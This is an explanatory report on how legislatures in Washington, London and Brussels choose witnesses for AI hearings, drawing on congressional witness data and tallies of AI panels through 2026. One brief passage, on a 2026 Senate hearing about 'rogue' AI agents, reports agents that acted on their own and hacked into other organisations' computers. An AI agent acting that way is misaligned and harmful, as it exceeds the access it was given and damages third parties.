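# Who testifies at legislative hearings on AI, and whether the choice of witnesses shapes the law

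## What is a legislative hearing, and who decides who speaks?

A legislative hearing is a public session at which a committee of lawmakers hears from and questions invited outsiders, who are called witnesses whether or not they speak under oath. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many hearings in Washington, London and Brussels have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). The witnesses have included company executives, professors, campaigners, officials, actors and bereaved parents.

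A committee has time to hear only a few witnesses, so someone has to choose them. If those who choose favour one kind of witness, lawmakers may hear a lot about some risks of AI and little about others, and may write their laws accordingly. Lawmakers may also decide what the law should say first and then invite people who agree with them. The testimony would match the law in both cases, but would have shaped it only in the first. The rules of invitation matter because they determine who can choose witnesses in either of these ways.

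### The United States Congress

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee may hold a hearing, but a bill can move forward without one, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff. If the committee wants the bill to advance, it holds a markup, a session at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A vote on the House or Senate floor follows. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the ones that get attention.

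A hearing can also take place before anyone has written a bill. *Hearings on the Hill*, a book on congressional witnesses by Ban, Park and You, calls a hearing on a specific bill a referral hearing and an exploratory one a non-referral hearing. Committees also hold hearings to check on government agencies, to investigate alleged wrongdoing and, in the Senate, to examine the president's nominees. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) says that what members learn at any of these often goes into legislation. Tracing the origins of an AI bill therefore means looking beyond the hearings held on that bill. A committee does not have to use what it heard or go on to a markup.

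Nobody has a right to testify. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and then the chair sends a letter of invitation, which may specify the aspects of the bill the witness should address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), some committees try to cover all reasonable points of view, while others invite only people who hold a particular one. Other members of the majority can recommend names, but the chair makes the final decision, and *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, describes the chair as the gatekeeper. The committee also decides the order in which witnesses speak. It can schedule one witness right after another to rebut the first, or give a celebrity a slot that will attract media coverage, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) mentions as routine.

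The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the minority party some protection. If most of the minority's members on a House committee ask before the hearing ends, they may call witnesses of their choice on at least one day. They seldom do so formally. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the rule a "backstop" because chairs usually agree to invite someone the minority wants rather than risk an extra day of hearings. The House Financial Services Committee had such an extra day in April 2017. Even then, the chair sets the date and format, and the majority judges what testimony is relevant. Some committees' rules can also narrow the right in practice. Under these rules, the minority may count its right as fulfilled once the chair has let it call a single witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules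 That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations, and senators rarely invoke it either.

Most people invited to testify accept, because a hearing gives their views free publicity. A committee can compel the others with a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone, though the chair must often consult or notify the senior minority member. Senate committees usually require that member's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). Committees use subpoenas mainly in investigations, so invitations matter much more for AI bills.

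House witnesses from outside government must also fill in a disclosure form. They attach a curriculum vitae, list any federal or foreign-government money that they or their organisation received in the past 36 months for work related to the hearing's subject, and state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any body with an interest in it. Knowingly giving false information is a crime, according to a form used by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021). Compliance is patchy. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that no witness from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had disclosed a federal grant or contract, although the council's annual report named six US government offices as major donors. The Investigative Reporting Workshop's *How we built the database of expert testimony* describes some forms that committees had mislabelled, filed under the wrong witness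 or updated well after the hearing. For AI, a larger gap is that the funding disclosure covers only money from governments, so a researcher whose institute takes donations from an AI company does not have to list them.

### A House panel in December 2023

On 6 December 2023 a subcommittee of the House oversight committee met to discuss President Biden's executive order on AI, then five weeks old, and the White House budget office's draft guidance on how federal agencies should use the technology. Republicans held the majority and Nancy Mace of South Carolina was in the chair. Five witnesses appear in the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024):

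- Samuel Hammond, senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank
- Daniel Ho, professor of law at Stanford
- Kate Goodloe of BSA, The Software Alliance, a trade association
- Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another trade association
- Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society

Only Chowdhury is labeled "Minority Witness". Democrats held six of the subcommittee's thirteen occupied seats and, going by that label, chose one of the five witnesses.

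Mace swore the witnesses in, told them that members had already read their written statements, and gave each five minutes. The only type of witness she had mentioned in her opening remarks was "industry witnesses," from whom she looked forward to hearing how the guidance would affect businesses that sell AI tools to the government. Hammond then argued that Congress should push agencies to adopt AI more aggressively. Ho made six recommendations, beginning with support for the agencies' chief AI officers and with recruitment.

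Organisations that did not testify also got their views into the record. Mace submitted written statements from the US Chamber of Commerce and three other groups, and a Republican colleague submitted comments from Workday, a software company. The transcript's index lists no outside organisation's document submitted by a Democrat. Counting only the people who spoke would miss some of the industry's input at this hearing.

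### The United Kingdom

At Westminster, the best-known hearings are held by select committees, which do not amend bills. They investigate a subject, question ministers and outsiders about it, and publish a report. Both the Commons and the Lords have them. Commons select committees usually have eleven members, shared among the parties in proportion to their seats in the House, but they try to agree on their reports across party lines.

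An inquiry starts with a public call for written evidence. Anyone may respond, but only people the committee invites can give oral evidence. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), the committee reads the submissions and then decides whom to question, perhaps because a submission was interesting or because the submissions left a gap. The University of Lincoln's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021) reports that only a small proportion of those who submit written evidence are asked to speak. Some witnesses never submitted any. Training slides from the UK Parliament (2021) explain that committees also find witnesses through suggestions from members and colleagues, by approaching people who have written relevant publications, and by searching the internet. A committee could therefore find an AI researcher through a readable blog or through a member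 who already knows them.

Much of this searching falls to the clerks, the permanent officials who run the committees. *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* (Geddes, 2018), which draws on fourteen weeks inside the Commons committee office and 43 interviews, puts a committee's usual full-time staff at around six. A Lords committee typically has a clerk, a policy analyst and an assistant, according to the University of Southampton's *Tips on how to engage with Parliament*. These staff work for the whole committee, whereas in Congress the two parties employ separate staffs. The transcript of the December 2023 hearing, for example, lists one staff director for the majority and another for the minority. A British clerk has less reason to look for witnesses who suit one side, though a clerk short of time may well go back to familiar names.

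Select committees can summon unwilling witnesses but cannot make the government act on what they say. The government should reply to a committee's report within two months but can reject it. Geddes cites a study of seven committees between 1997 and 2010, in which ministers accepted 40% of recommendations overall but only 14% of those that called for large changes. A witness who wants a new rule on AI has to persuade the committee and then the government, and may wait years for a bill.

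Bills go instead to a public bill committee, a temporary committee of MPs that examines one bill line by line. Since 2006 these committees have been able to hear witnesses before they start on the text, although they do not normally do so for bills that began in the Lords. The government has a majority on the committee, party managers largely settle the list of witnesses, and the cross-party habits of select committees are, according to Geddes, almost entirely absent. These hearings are the nearest British counterpart to an American referral hearing because the witnesses have a published bill in front of them, but by then the government has committed itself to a text.

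### The European Parliament

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament cannot introduce them, but it amends and adopts them with the member states' ministers. A parliamentary committee may hold a hearing with experts when it considers one essential to its work on a subject, according to the European Parliament's *Hearings* page, and two or more committees may hold one jointly. In February 2026, the industry committee heard five experts, including a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, on a proposed European Competitiveness Fund. A hearing on consumer protection brought together academics, consumer and business organisations, national authorities and the Commission.

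One person has less control over the choice of speakers in the Parliament than in Congress. The Parliament's members sit in political groups, which are alliances of like-minded national parties, and each group appoints a coordinator on every committee. The coordinators negotiate over whether to hold a hearing and whom to invite. The rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position on a proposed law, can suggest names. The rapporteur also writes the first set of amendments, so a speaker may achieve more by impressing the rapporteur than by impressing everyone else in the room.

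Outsiders also influence EU laws earlier, while the Commission is drafting them. The Commission runs public consultations, where anyone may answer a questionnaire or send in a paper, and appoints expert groups to advise its officials. These are not hearings, because officials receive the advice and no elected member questions the adviser in public. But some of the sharpest disputes in Brussels over the choice of AI experts have concerned the Commission's groups.

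### Sorting witnesses into kinds

Comparing panels requires sorting witnesses into groups. Ban and colleagues sorted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types of organisation. They used affiliation because a committee can easily see it when inviting a witness, whereas ideology is hard to measure. They warn that organisations of the same type can differ widely in their politics. Six broader categories are enough for AI hearings.

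| Category | Who belongs in it | Nearest types in Ban and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Current staff of companies and trade associations | Corporation; trade association |
| Academic | University staff and fellows | Think tank and university |
| Civil society | People speaking for charities, campaign groups, unions, think tanks and other non-profits | Non-profit; labour union; membership association; think tank and university |
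| Government | Officials, regulators and elected politicians at any level | Bureaucrat; congressional; state and local government |
| Lived experience | People who speak because of what happened to them or their family | Citizen |
| Celebrity | People who owe the invitation mainly to their fame | None |

Former employees of AI companies count as a separate group of witnesses when they testify about the company they left. They know the industry from the inside but no longer answer to it, and they often criticize it.

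Many witnesses fit two categories. This report classifies them by the affiliation on the committee's witness list and notes the second affiliation where it is known. A professor who advises an AI company counts as an academic if the committee lists a university, and a famous chief executive counts as an industry witness. Where the list gives no organisation, the reason for the invitation determines the category, so a film star who testifies about a fake video of themselves counts as a celebrity. Anyone can check these classifications against the record, but they understate the industry's ties because people with several posts tend to appear under the most neutral one.

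By this rule, the December 2023 panel had two industry witnesses, two academics and one witness from civil society. Ban and colleagues put think tanks and universities in a single category, which would group Hammond with Ho and Chowdhury and raise the panel's research share from 40% to 60%. Comparing percentages from different studies of AI hearings therefore requires checking how each study classifies witnesses.

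### What hearings are for

Political scientists disagree about why committees call witnesses, and each explanation implies something different about whether the choice of witnesses could affect a law.

In his informational theory, published in 1991, Keith Krehbiel argued that committees exist so that some members learn enough about a subject to reduce the whole chamber's uncertainty about what a bill would do. Legislators can read a bill that makes AI developers apply for a licence, for example, but they cannot be sure whether it would prevent accidents or merely keep small firms out of the market. Hearings are one of the places where committee members learn. If Krehbiel is right, different witnesses would leave members with different beliefs and could produce a different bill. The theory best fits exploratory hearings, where the chair has no text to defend and, as Ban and colleagues found,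 universities, think tanks and officials get a larger share of the invitations.

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) explains what members of Congress do by their wish to be re-elected. One way to please voters is what Mayhew called position taking, or saying things in public that voters will like. This can help members whether or not a law follows. Hearings give them a good opportunity to do it, and a sympathetic witness helps. On this account, members settle on a position before they choose a witness, so testimony and bill would agree even if the testimony had changed nobody's mind. The two theories can be hard to tell apart from what members say. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a framework for AI legislation, told the witnesses, "I can go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments". Ban and colleagues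 quote this as a sign that testimony is useful to lawmakers. A follower of Mayhew would point out that the framework already existed and that earlier testimony was a convenient way to justify it in public.

The third answer comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was writing about democracy in general, not committees. For Habermas, a law is legitimate if the people subject to it could agree to it after an open discussion in which the better argument wins, whoever makes it. By this standard, a hearing should let all the affected groups speak, and the participants should give reasons and answer objections. Leaving a group out is then a flaw even if the bill turns out well. One of the clerks Geddes interviewed said something close to this: people unhappy with a policy might stay unhappy, but the committee had at least let them say what they thought. The standard is hard to meet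 in Congress, where House members normally question witnesses in five-minute turns, which rarely leave enough time to pursue a disagreement.

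## What do committees look for when they choose witnesses?

Committees should invite the people who know most about a subject if Krehbiel is right, and people who will back a position members already hold if Mayhew is right. Invitations leave a public record, so researchers can check whom committees choose. Ban and colleagues used their data on 755,540 congressional witnesses to work out when committees prefer experts to other witnesses. The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and cover every subject Congress deals with, so they provide a baseline for AI hearings rather than a description of them.

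### Who usually gets a seat

Ban and colleagues took each witness's name and affiliation from ProQuest Congressional, a commercial database of congressional records. They matched the affiliations, partly by computer and partly by hand, to a list of about a million organisations compiled from lobbying registers, political donation records, lists of federal agencies and other directories. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. The first column below gives shares of the remaining 732,021. The other columns come from the team's tests on House hearings about legislation.

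| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses, 1960–2018 | Average share of a House legislative panel | Change when the hearing is on a bill | Change when the president is from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials ("bureaucrats") | 24.98% | 34.8% | −7.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Congress itself | 9.81% | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Membership associations | 9.44% | 7.8% | +3.1 | no clear change |
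| Corporations | 8.85% | 8.1% | −1.6 | no clear change |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45% | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Non-profits | 7.52% | 6.7% | +0.8 | no clear change |
| Trade associations | 6.48% | 5.7% | +1.9 | no clear change |
| Citizens | 2.77% | not given | not given | not given |
| Labour unions | 2.29% | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

State and local governments supplied another 10.56% of witnesses, and eight smaller types, such as farming groups, health-care bodies and judges, made up the rest. Officials have a larger share in the second column than in the first partly because the second column counts every hearing equally. A hearing with two witnesses, both from the Pentagon, counts as much there as one with thirty witnesses from across the country.

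Corporations and trade associations together account for about 15% of witnesses. On the House panel of December 2023, industry's share was 40%, with two trade associations among the five witnesses. One panel is far too few to draw conclusions from, but 15% is a useful baseline for judging claims that industry dominates AI hearings. The right comparison also depends on the committee. Officials fill most of the seats at the House committees on armed services, foreign affairs and veterans, while business has a larger presence at Agriculture, Banking, Small Business, and Energy and Commerce. If AI hearings follow that pattern, one on military AI would include few companies and one on consumer chatbots would include more, even if both chairs were equally friendly to the industry.

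Committees also hear far fewer witnesses than they used to, so campaign groups that want to testify about AI are competing for far fewer invitations than their predecessors were in the 1970s. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and the Senate's peak was 17,027 a few years earlier. By the end of the period studied, the numbers had fallen to roughly a fifth of those levels. Ban and colleagues suggest several causes, including a 1995 reform that cut the number of subcommittees and the increasing time members spend raising money. Over the same decades, the share of witnesses who were researchers rose slowly, while the shares from membership associations and local governments fell.

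### Before and after there is a bill

What a chair wants to learn from a hearing may depend on whether the chair ties it to a specific bill. Ban and colleagues reasoned that a chair with no bill to defend is freer to ask open questions and would want what they call analytical information, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could show to be false. Officials and researchers offer the most of it. A chair who has put a bill in front of the committee has different worries, such as which groups will object and whether the bill can pass, and people who speak for large memberships can answer those questions.

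The team tested this on about 31,000 House hearings, with a regression that controlled for differences between committees, subjects and Congresses, and for some committee features, including size and how far apart the two parties were. Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses than exploratory hearings (the average was 9.8), and the witnesses were more mixed.

To measure the mix, the researchers squared each type's share of the panel, added the squares and subtracted the total from one. A panel of only officials scores 0, and five witnesses of five different types score 0.8. In the December 2023 hearing, three witnesses came from think tanks or universities and two from trade associations, which gives 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, a little below the House average of 0.54. A bill raised the score by about 0.06.

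The shares moved mostly as the team had expected. When there was a bill, officials' share fell by 7.6 percentage points and researchers' by 1.9, while membership associations, trade associations and unions all gained. The largest gain, which the article reports only in its appendix, went to witnesses from Congress itself, and it equaled nearly half of the total share that other types lost. This category includes staff of bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, but the gain probably also reflects members who come to speak for their own bills. If so, part of the change has little to do with committees seeking information.

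Industry's total share of witnesses hardly changes once there is a bill to discuss, but it shifts slightly from corporations, which lose 1.6 points, to trade associations, which gain 1.9. This matters for a technical subject like AI. An engineer or chief executive from an AI company can be asked how a model behaves under testing, and may have to answer from direct knowledge. A trade association's witness is better placed to tell the committee which version of a testing rule its members would accept.

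These effects are modest. On five-person panels, a 1.9-point fall in the research share means one fewer academic in about every ten hearings, which is too small a change to notice by watching AI hearings one at a time.

Also, the chair of a hearing without a bill may still have a position. Blumenthal, for instance, already had a framework, and other chairs may have an unpublished draft or just a firm opinion. The comparison may therefore understate how differently committees behave when they are undecided.

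A second difficulty is how the team separated hearings on legislation from oversight and investigative hearings, which it left out of the tests. It excluded any hearing whose description contained a word from a list that included "review", "impact" and "information". An exploratory session on the impact of AI on jobs could therefore have counted as oversight.

### When the president belongs to the other party

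Federal officials usually know more than anyone else about how a rule works once an agency has to apply it, but they also work for the president. Under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House, a committee chair who invites them gets their expertise but gives the other party a platform. Ban and colleagues found that officials' share of House legislative panels was 2.6 percentage points lower under divided government than when one party held both the House and the presidency. Researchers' share was about two points higher, a gain of over a fifth of their usual share, and the share of witnesses from Congress was one point higher. The number of witnesses and the mix of types stayed about the same.

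The team then looked at whether the president cared about the subject, judging by how often it came up in State of the Union addresses. Divided government lowered the officials' share by 1.3 points on subjects the president seldom mentioned and by 2.9 points on the president's priorities. According to the estimates in the appendix, almost all of the difference comes from the president's allies, who invited more officials when the subject was a presidential priority. Opponents invited about the same share either way.

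Besides partisanship, the obvious explanation, a chair might have a good practical reason to leave officials out. In the working paper *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You found that federal officials gave significantly less analytical information in testimony under divided government, whether they were political appointees or career staff. Witnesses from outside the executive showed no such drop. A chair who expects guarded answers from an agency may reasonably call a professor instead. Whatever the chair's reason, the committee hears from fewer officials and learns less from those who come.

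A Senate health committee hearing on COVID-19 in March 2020 illustrates the friendlier arrangement. The committee's chair, Lamar Alexander, and the president were both Republicans. As Ban and colleagues recount in their book, all four witnesses were federal health officials, including Anthony Fauci, and Alexander described each one's experience to explain why the public could rely on them. The House panel of December 2023 met under divided government and heard from no federal official. That fits the pattern, although this may well have been an oversight hearing, a type the tests exclude.

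The comparison with COVID-19 is limited because the government employed many of the leading experts on infectious disease, whereas much of the detailed knowledge about the most capable AI models is held by the companies that build them. A House committee that leaves out officials may therefore lose little insight into the technology. But it would lose advice on whether an agency has the staff and legal powers to run, for example, a licensing scheme for AI developers, which a professor of computer science can't easily supply.

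The mix of witnesses changes only slightly with the party that controls the House. Under a Democratic majority, trade associations' share of the average panel was 1.2 percentage points lower and unions' share was 0.3 points higher. The team found no reliable difference in the share of officials or researchers.

### Losing the technology advisers

Congress used to have its own experts on new technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which wrote reports at the request of committees and helped their staff make sense of competing scientific opinions. Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections on a programme of smaller government, and in 1995 they abolished the office.

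Two House committees had relied on the office far more than the others: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space and Technology. Ban and colleagues used this for a difference-in-differences test, which compared how these two committees changed after losing the office in 1995 with how the other committees changed over the same time. Anything that affected all committees alike in 1995 should cancel out, leaving an estimate of the effect of losing the office.

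In the three Congresses before the closure, researchers' share of witnesses followed the same trend at the two committees as elsewhere, with estimated differences all below 0.7 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two committees then fell behind the others by 4.6 points in 1995–96, 1.7 points in the next Congress and 3.7 in the one after that. Researchers had averaged 7.3% of witnesses before the reform, so even the smallest of these gaps is about a quarter of their usual share. The two committees also heard about two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–96, relative to the others, but that gap was not clear in later years.

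Ban and colleagues attribute this to the expertise needed to find the right scientist. A committee that has lost its scientific advisers has more need of outside scientists but is less able to find them. OTA staff knew the field and could tell a committee whom to call. Without them, committee staff, whose numbers the House had cut in the same year, had to search for themselves.

The staff cuts make the result harder to interpret. They hit every committee, so their effects should cancel out unless committees with technical subjects needed their staff more. The affected group also had only two committees, so something peculiar to either one, such as a new chair with little patience for academics, could be mistaken for an effect of the closure. The test did not examine who took the researchers' places, so it does not support the claim that companies filled them.

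Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI. In 2023, committees facing a sudden demand for hearings on ChatGPT had no OTA to consult about which machine-learning researchers to invite. A short-staffed office without that advice will tend to call people who are already well known, or whose organisations have someone in Washington to suggest them. This favours large AI companies, which meet both conditions, over most university laboratories, which meet neither. This is an inference from the 1995 result, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on AI hearings.

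### Advocacy or a search for information?

Ban, Park and You (2025) argue in *How Congress Gathers Information*, a summary of their book, that legislators choose witnesses strategically, picking those who "align with their legislative goals and political interests". Sachs (2000) gives a more generous, official view in *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide for congressional staff, which describes hearings as the main formal way committees collect and analyse information early in policymaking. The Congressional Research Service also notes that committees often seat witnesses with divergent views together on a panel, which suggests that promoting one side is not their only aim.

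Some of the evidence supports the generous view that committees are trying to learn. They lean towards the most analytical witnesses when they are not promoting a bill. They also hold more hearings when members have something urgent to find out. Ban and colleagues counted five hearings that mentioned the coronavirus in January 2020, 39 in February and more than fifty in the first two weeks of March. A follower of Mayhew would reply that voters were also paying attention by March. Kornberg, in *Inside Congressional Committees*, drew on interviews with insiders and an analysis of the language used in hearings, and found that committee work can be more deliberative and productive than floor proceedings.

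Committee members sometimes use hearings to grandstand rather than to learn from the experts they invited. Ju Yeon Park, who co-wrote the witness study, has developed a measure of this behaviour. According to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), it covers political theatre, insulting the other side, praising one's own, grilling witnesses and taking policy positions, as opposed to asking for information. Park argues that committee members grandstand when they have little power over legislation. Grandstanding may also help them win votes, since members who do it more in one Congress than in the previous one tend to see their vote share rise, according to Roll Call.

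*Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, presented at a conference in 2026) applied this measure to how members questioned researchers in hearings from 1997 to 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned research witnesses, especially those from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more towards researchers.

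None of this is what one would expect if members had invited the researchers purely to learn from them. But the member who asks a hostile question is often not the one who wanted the witness there. Some of the grandstanding may come from members attacking the other party's expert, in which case we can learn little from it about why the expert was invited. For AI, the differences between issues may matter more than the average. A technical session on how to test models could go quite differently from one on whether chatbots are politically biased, even with the same professors.

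The argument is hard to settle mainly because a witness's affiliation doesn't show their opinion. Hammond and Chowdhury fall into the same research category, yet the Democrats apparently chose only Chowdhury. A chair could give every research seat to people who already agreed with the bill, and in the dataset the committee would still appear to be seeking expertise. Similarly, the extra researchers who appear under divided government could be either neutral or friendly substitutes for the missing officials.

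The advocacy reading is therefore hard to rule out with these data, and the strongest version of the informational reading looks wrong. If committees cared only about information, the president's party would not affect how many officials they invited, except to the extent that officials become less candid. The most defensible position seems to be that chairs look for people who know something useful, but only among those whose testimony they find acceptable. Even a chair who is determined to pass an AI bill has reasons to find out where it might fail in court or be impossible to enforce, and a sympathetic expert can explain that as well as a hostile one. The same chair has much less reason to ask a panel whether the bill should exist at all.

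## Who has testified on AI in the US Congress?

Nobody seems to have published a count of all the witnesses Congress has heard on AI. The closest is Leach's (2026) *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which analysed all 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. An appendix lists the 21 witnesses, with each one's affiliation and the interest they represented. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Whether the appendix supports this depends on who counts as industry.

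### Six hearings under Senator Blumenthal

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Its first witnesses, in May 2023, were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor. Later panels included senior executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, university researchers, publishers and broadcasters, and the heads of three small companies that work on deepfakes. Most of the witnesses on the last panel had left large AI companies.

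Leach put several witnesses in two categories. Marcus, for example, is listed under both "Academia" and "Tech Industry". The appendix therefore supports at least three different counts.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Number out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff of technology companies | Altman, Montgomery, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed, Ben Colman, Rijul Gupta | 8 | 38% |
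| Current staff of any company or trade association | The eight above, plus Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt and Roger Lynch from the media | 11 | 52% |
| Anyone with a past or present technology-industry label | The eight above, plus Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders | 13 | 62% |

The 62% figure comes closest to Leach's description, but it groups Saunders, who had left OpenAI, with Altman, who runs it. The 52% figure follows the rule used for the House panel of December 2023, so it is the one to compare with other hearings. However, it counts the three media witnesses as industry, and they testified at a hearing on the future of journalism while publishers were fighting AI developers over the use of their articles as training data. Including them makes sense when measuring how many witnesses came from business, but it overstates how many were there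 to defend AI companies. The 38% figure is a better measure of that, and it is hard to call that share overwhelming.

These numbers could change depending on how two witnesses are classified. Mitchell had left Google but was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Counting that as a current industry job raises the 38% to 43% and the 52% to 57%. The appendix lists David Evan Harris as an academic who was "formerly" in civil society, but the first affiliation Leach gives for him is senior policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group. Nobody else on the list worked for a civil-society body at the time. Going by Leach's labels, six hearings on how to govern AI had no civil-society witnesses, or one in total if Harris is counted.

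Seven of the 21 witnesses (33%) held a university post, about four times the share that think tanks and universities together have at hearings on all subjects. Campaigners, unions and government officials were less well represented than usual. The only official was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke about elections.

In the body of the article, Leach writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants", which differs from the earlier figure but cites the same appendix. The appendix lists 21 names, and Leach's description of the method also gives 21. Leaving out a hearing or two doesn't explain the difference, because each panel had three or four witnesses and no combination of whole panels adds up to sixteen. Ten of sixteen is 62.5%, almost the same as the widest count, so the slip does little damage to Leach's argument. But the figure is worth little as a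 citation, because nobody can identify the ten people it counts. To Leach's credit, the appendix names the witnesses, so readers can check the count themselves.

Six hearings by one subcommittee also can't represent the whole of Congress. Civil society was missing from Blumenthal's panels but appeared on others. In March 2023, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaigning non-profit, testified on AI before the House Oversight Committee, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

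### Panels from 2025 and 2026

Five committees do a large part of Congress's work on AI: Commerce and Judiciary in the Senate, and Energy and Commerce, Science, and Oversight in the House. The table sorts the witnesses at six of their hearings with AI in the title, held between January 2025 and early December 2026. The tally is illustrative because the committees held other AI hearings in that period.

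| Date | Committee | Hearing | Witnesses | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | 4 | 4 | None |
| 16 September 2025 | Senate Judiciary | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots | 5 | 0 | 3 lived experience, 2 civil society |
| 3 March 2026 | Senate Commerce | Less Hype, More Help | 4 | 3 | 1 civil society |
| 30 July 2026 | Senate Commerce | Intelligent Networks | 3 | 2 | 1 government |
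| 1 December 2026 | House Science | Innovation at Work | 4 | 2 | 1 academic, 1 unclear |
| 2 December 2026 | House Oversight | Defend, Detect, Disclose | 4 | 1 | 3 civil society |
| **Total** | | | **24** | **12 (50%)** | **12 (50%)** |

The Commerce names come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) and two later notices, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) and *Intelligent Networks* (2026). According to the July notice, another witness might join. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists the president of A11yVets but does not indicate whether A11yVets is a business or a charity. Because of these two uncertainties, industry's share could be anywhere from 48% to 56%.

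The table has no row for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its press release *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes a Mr McKnight and a Dr Pannu answering three Republicans, but omits the two witnesses' employers.

Half of the 24 witnesses came from industry, compared with about 15% at hearings on all subjects. A few mistakes in sorting the witnesses would not account for a gap that large. The industry share varied widely by committee. At Senate Commerce, nine of the eleven witnesses (82%) came from industry, while at the other three committees combined, three of thirteen (23%) did.

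The subject of the hearing, which the chair chooses, seems to explain much of this. Four hearings had titles about what AI can do for the economy, science or communications, and 11 of their 15 witnesses came from industry. Two had titles about harm or security incidents, and one of their nine witnesses came from industry.

#### Parties and chambers

Republicans chaired all six hearings, so the tally alone doesn't show how the parties differ. Industry had 50% of the seats in these hearings and 52% in the series chaired by Blumenthal, a Democrat, which suggests that the parties differ little. The comparison is weak because the committees and subjects were different.

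The differences among Republicans are easier to see. Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce hearing with four executives and nobody else. Josh Hawley chaired the chatbot hearing, where, as Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, records, the witnesses were three parents, Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. A year later, on 30 September 2026, Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves and had in some cases hacked into other organisations' computers. That was for a Homeland Security subcommittee and so falls outside the tally. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) lists the panel:

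- Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a cyber-security company

Only Gaudette came from an established industry. Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design, which puts him at odds with much of his party, and both panels suit that aim. An observer who knew only the chair's party could have predicted very little about who would testify at either hearing.

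In the tally, industry had nine of sixteen seats in the Senate (56%) and three of eight in the House (38%). Senate Commerce again accounts for most of that gap. Two House panels are far too few to show that the chambers differ.

#### What the categories miss

Only two of the twelve industry witnesses, Altman and Smith, came from companies that build or sell the large general-purpose models at the centre of the debate over AI's dangers. Both appeared at the same hearing. The other ten came from companies that made chips, rented out computing power, built robots, ran telephone networks or developed drugs. In March 2026, for instance, Commerce heard from Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, and from Siemens, whose witness reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime. These witnesses know a lot about using AI at work but have no special insight into the safety of new models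 like OpenAI's.

The table's civil-society column is just as mixed. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that two witnesses counted in that column gave very different advice at the Oversight hearing on 2 December 2026. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute looked mainly to the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers, while Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted mandatory testing, incident reporting and independent evaluation for frontier developers.

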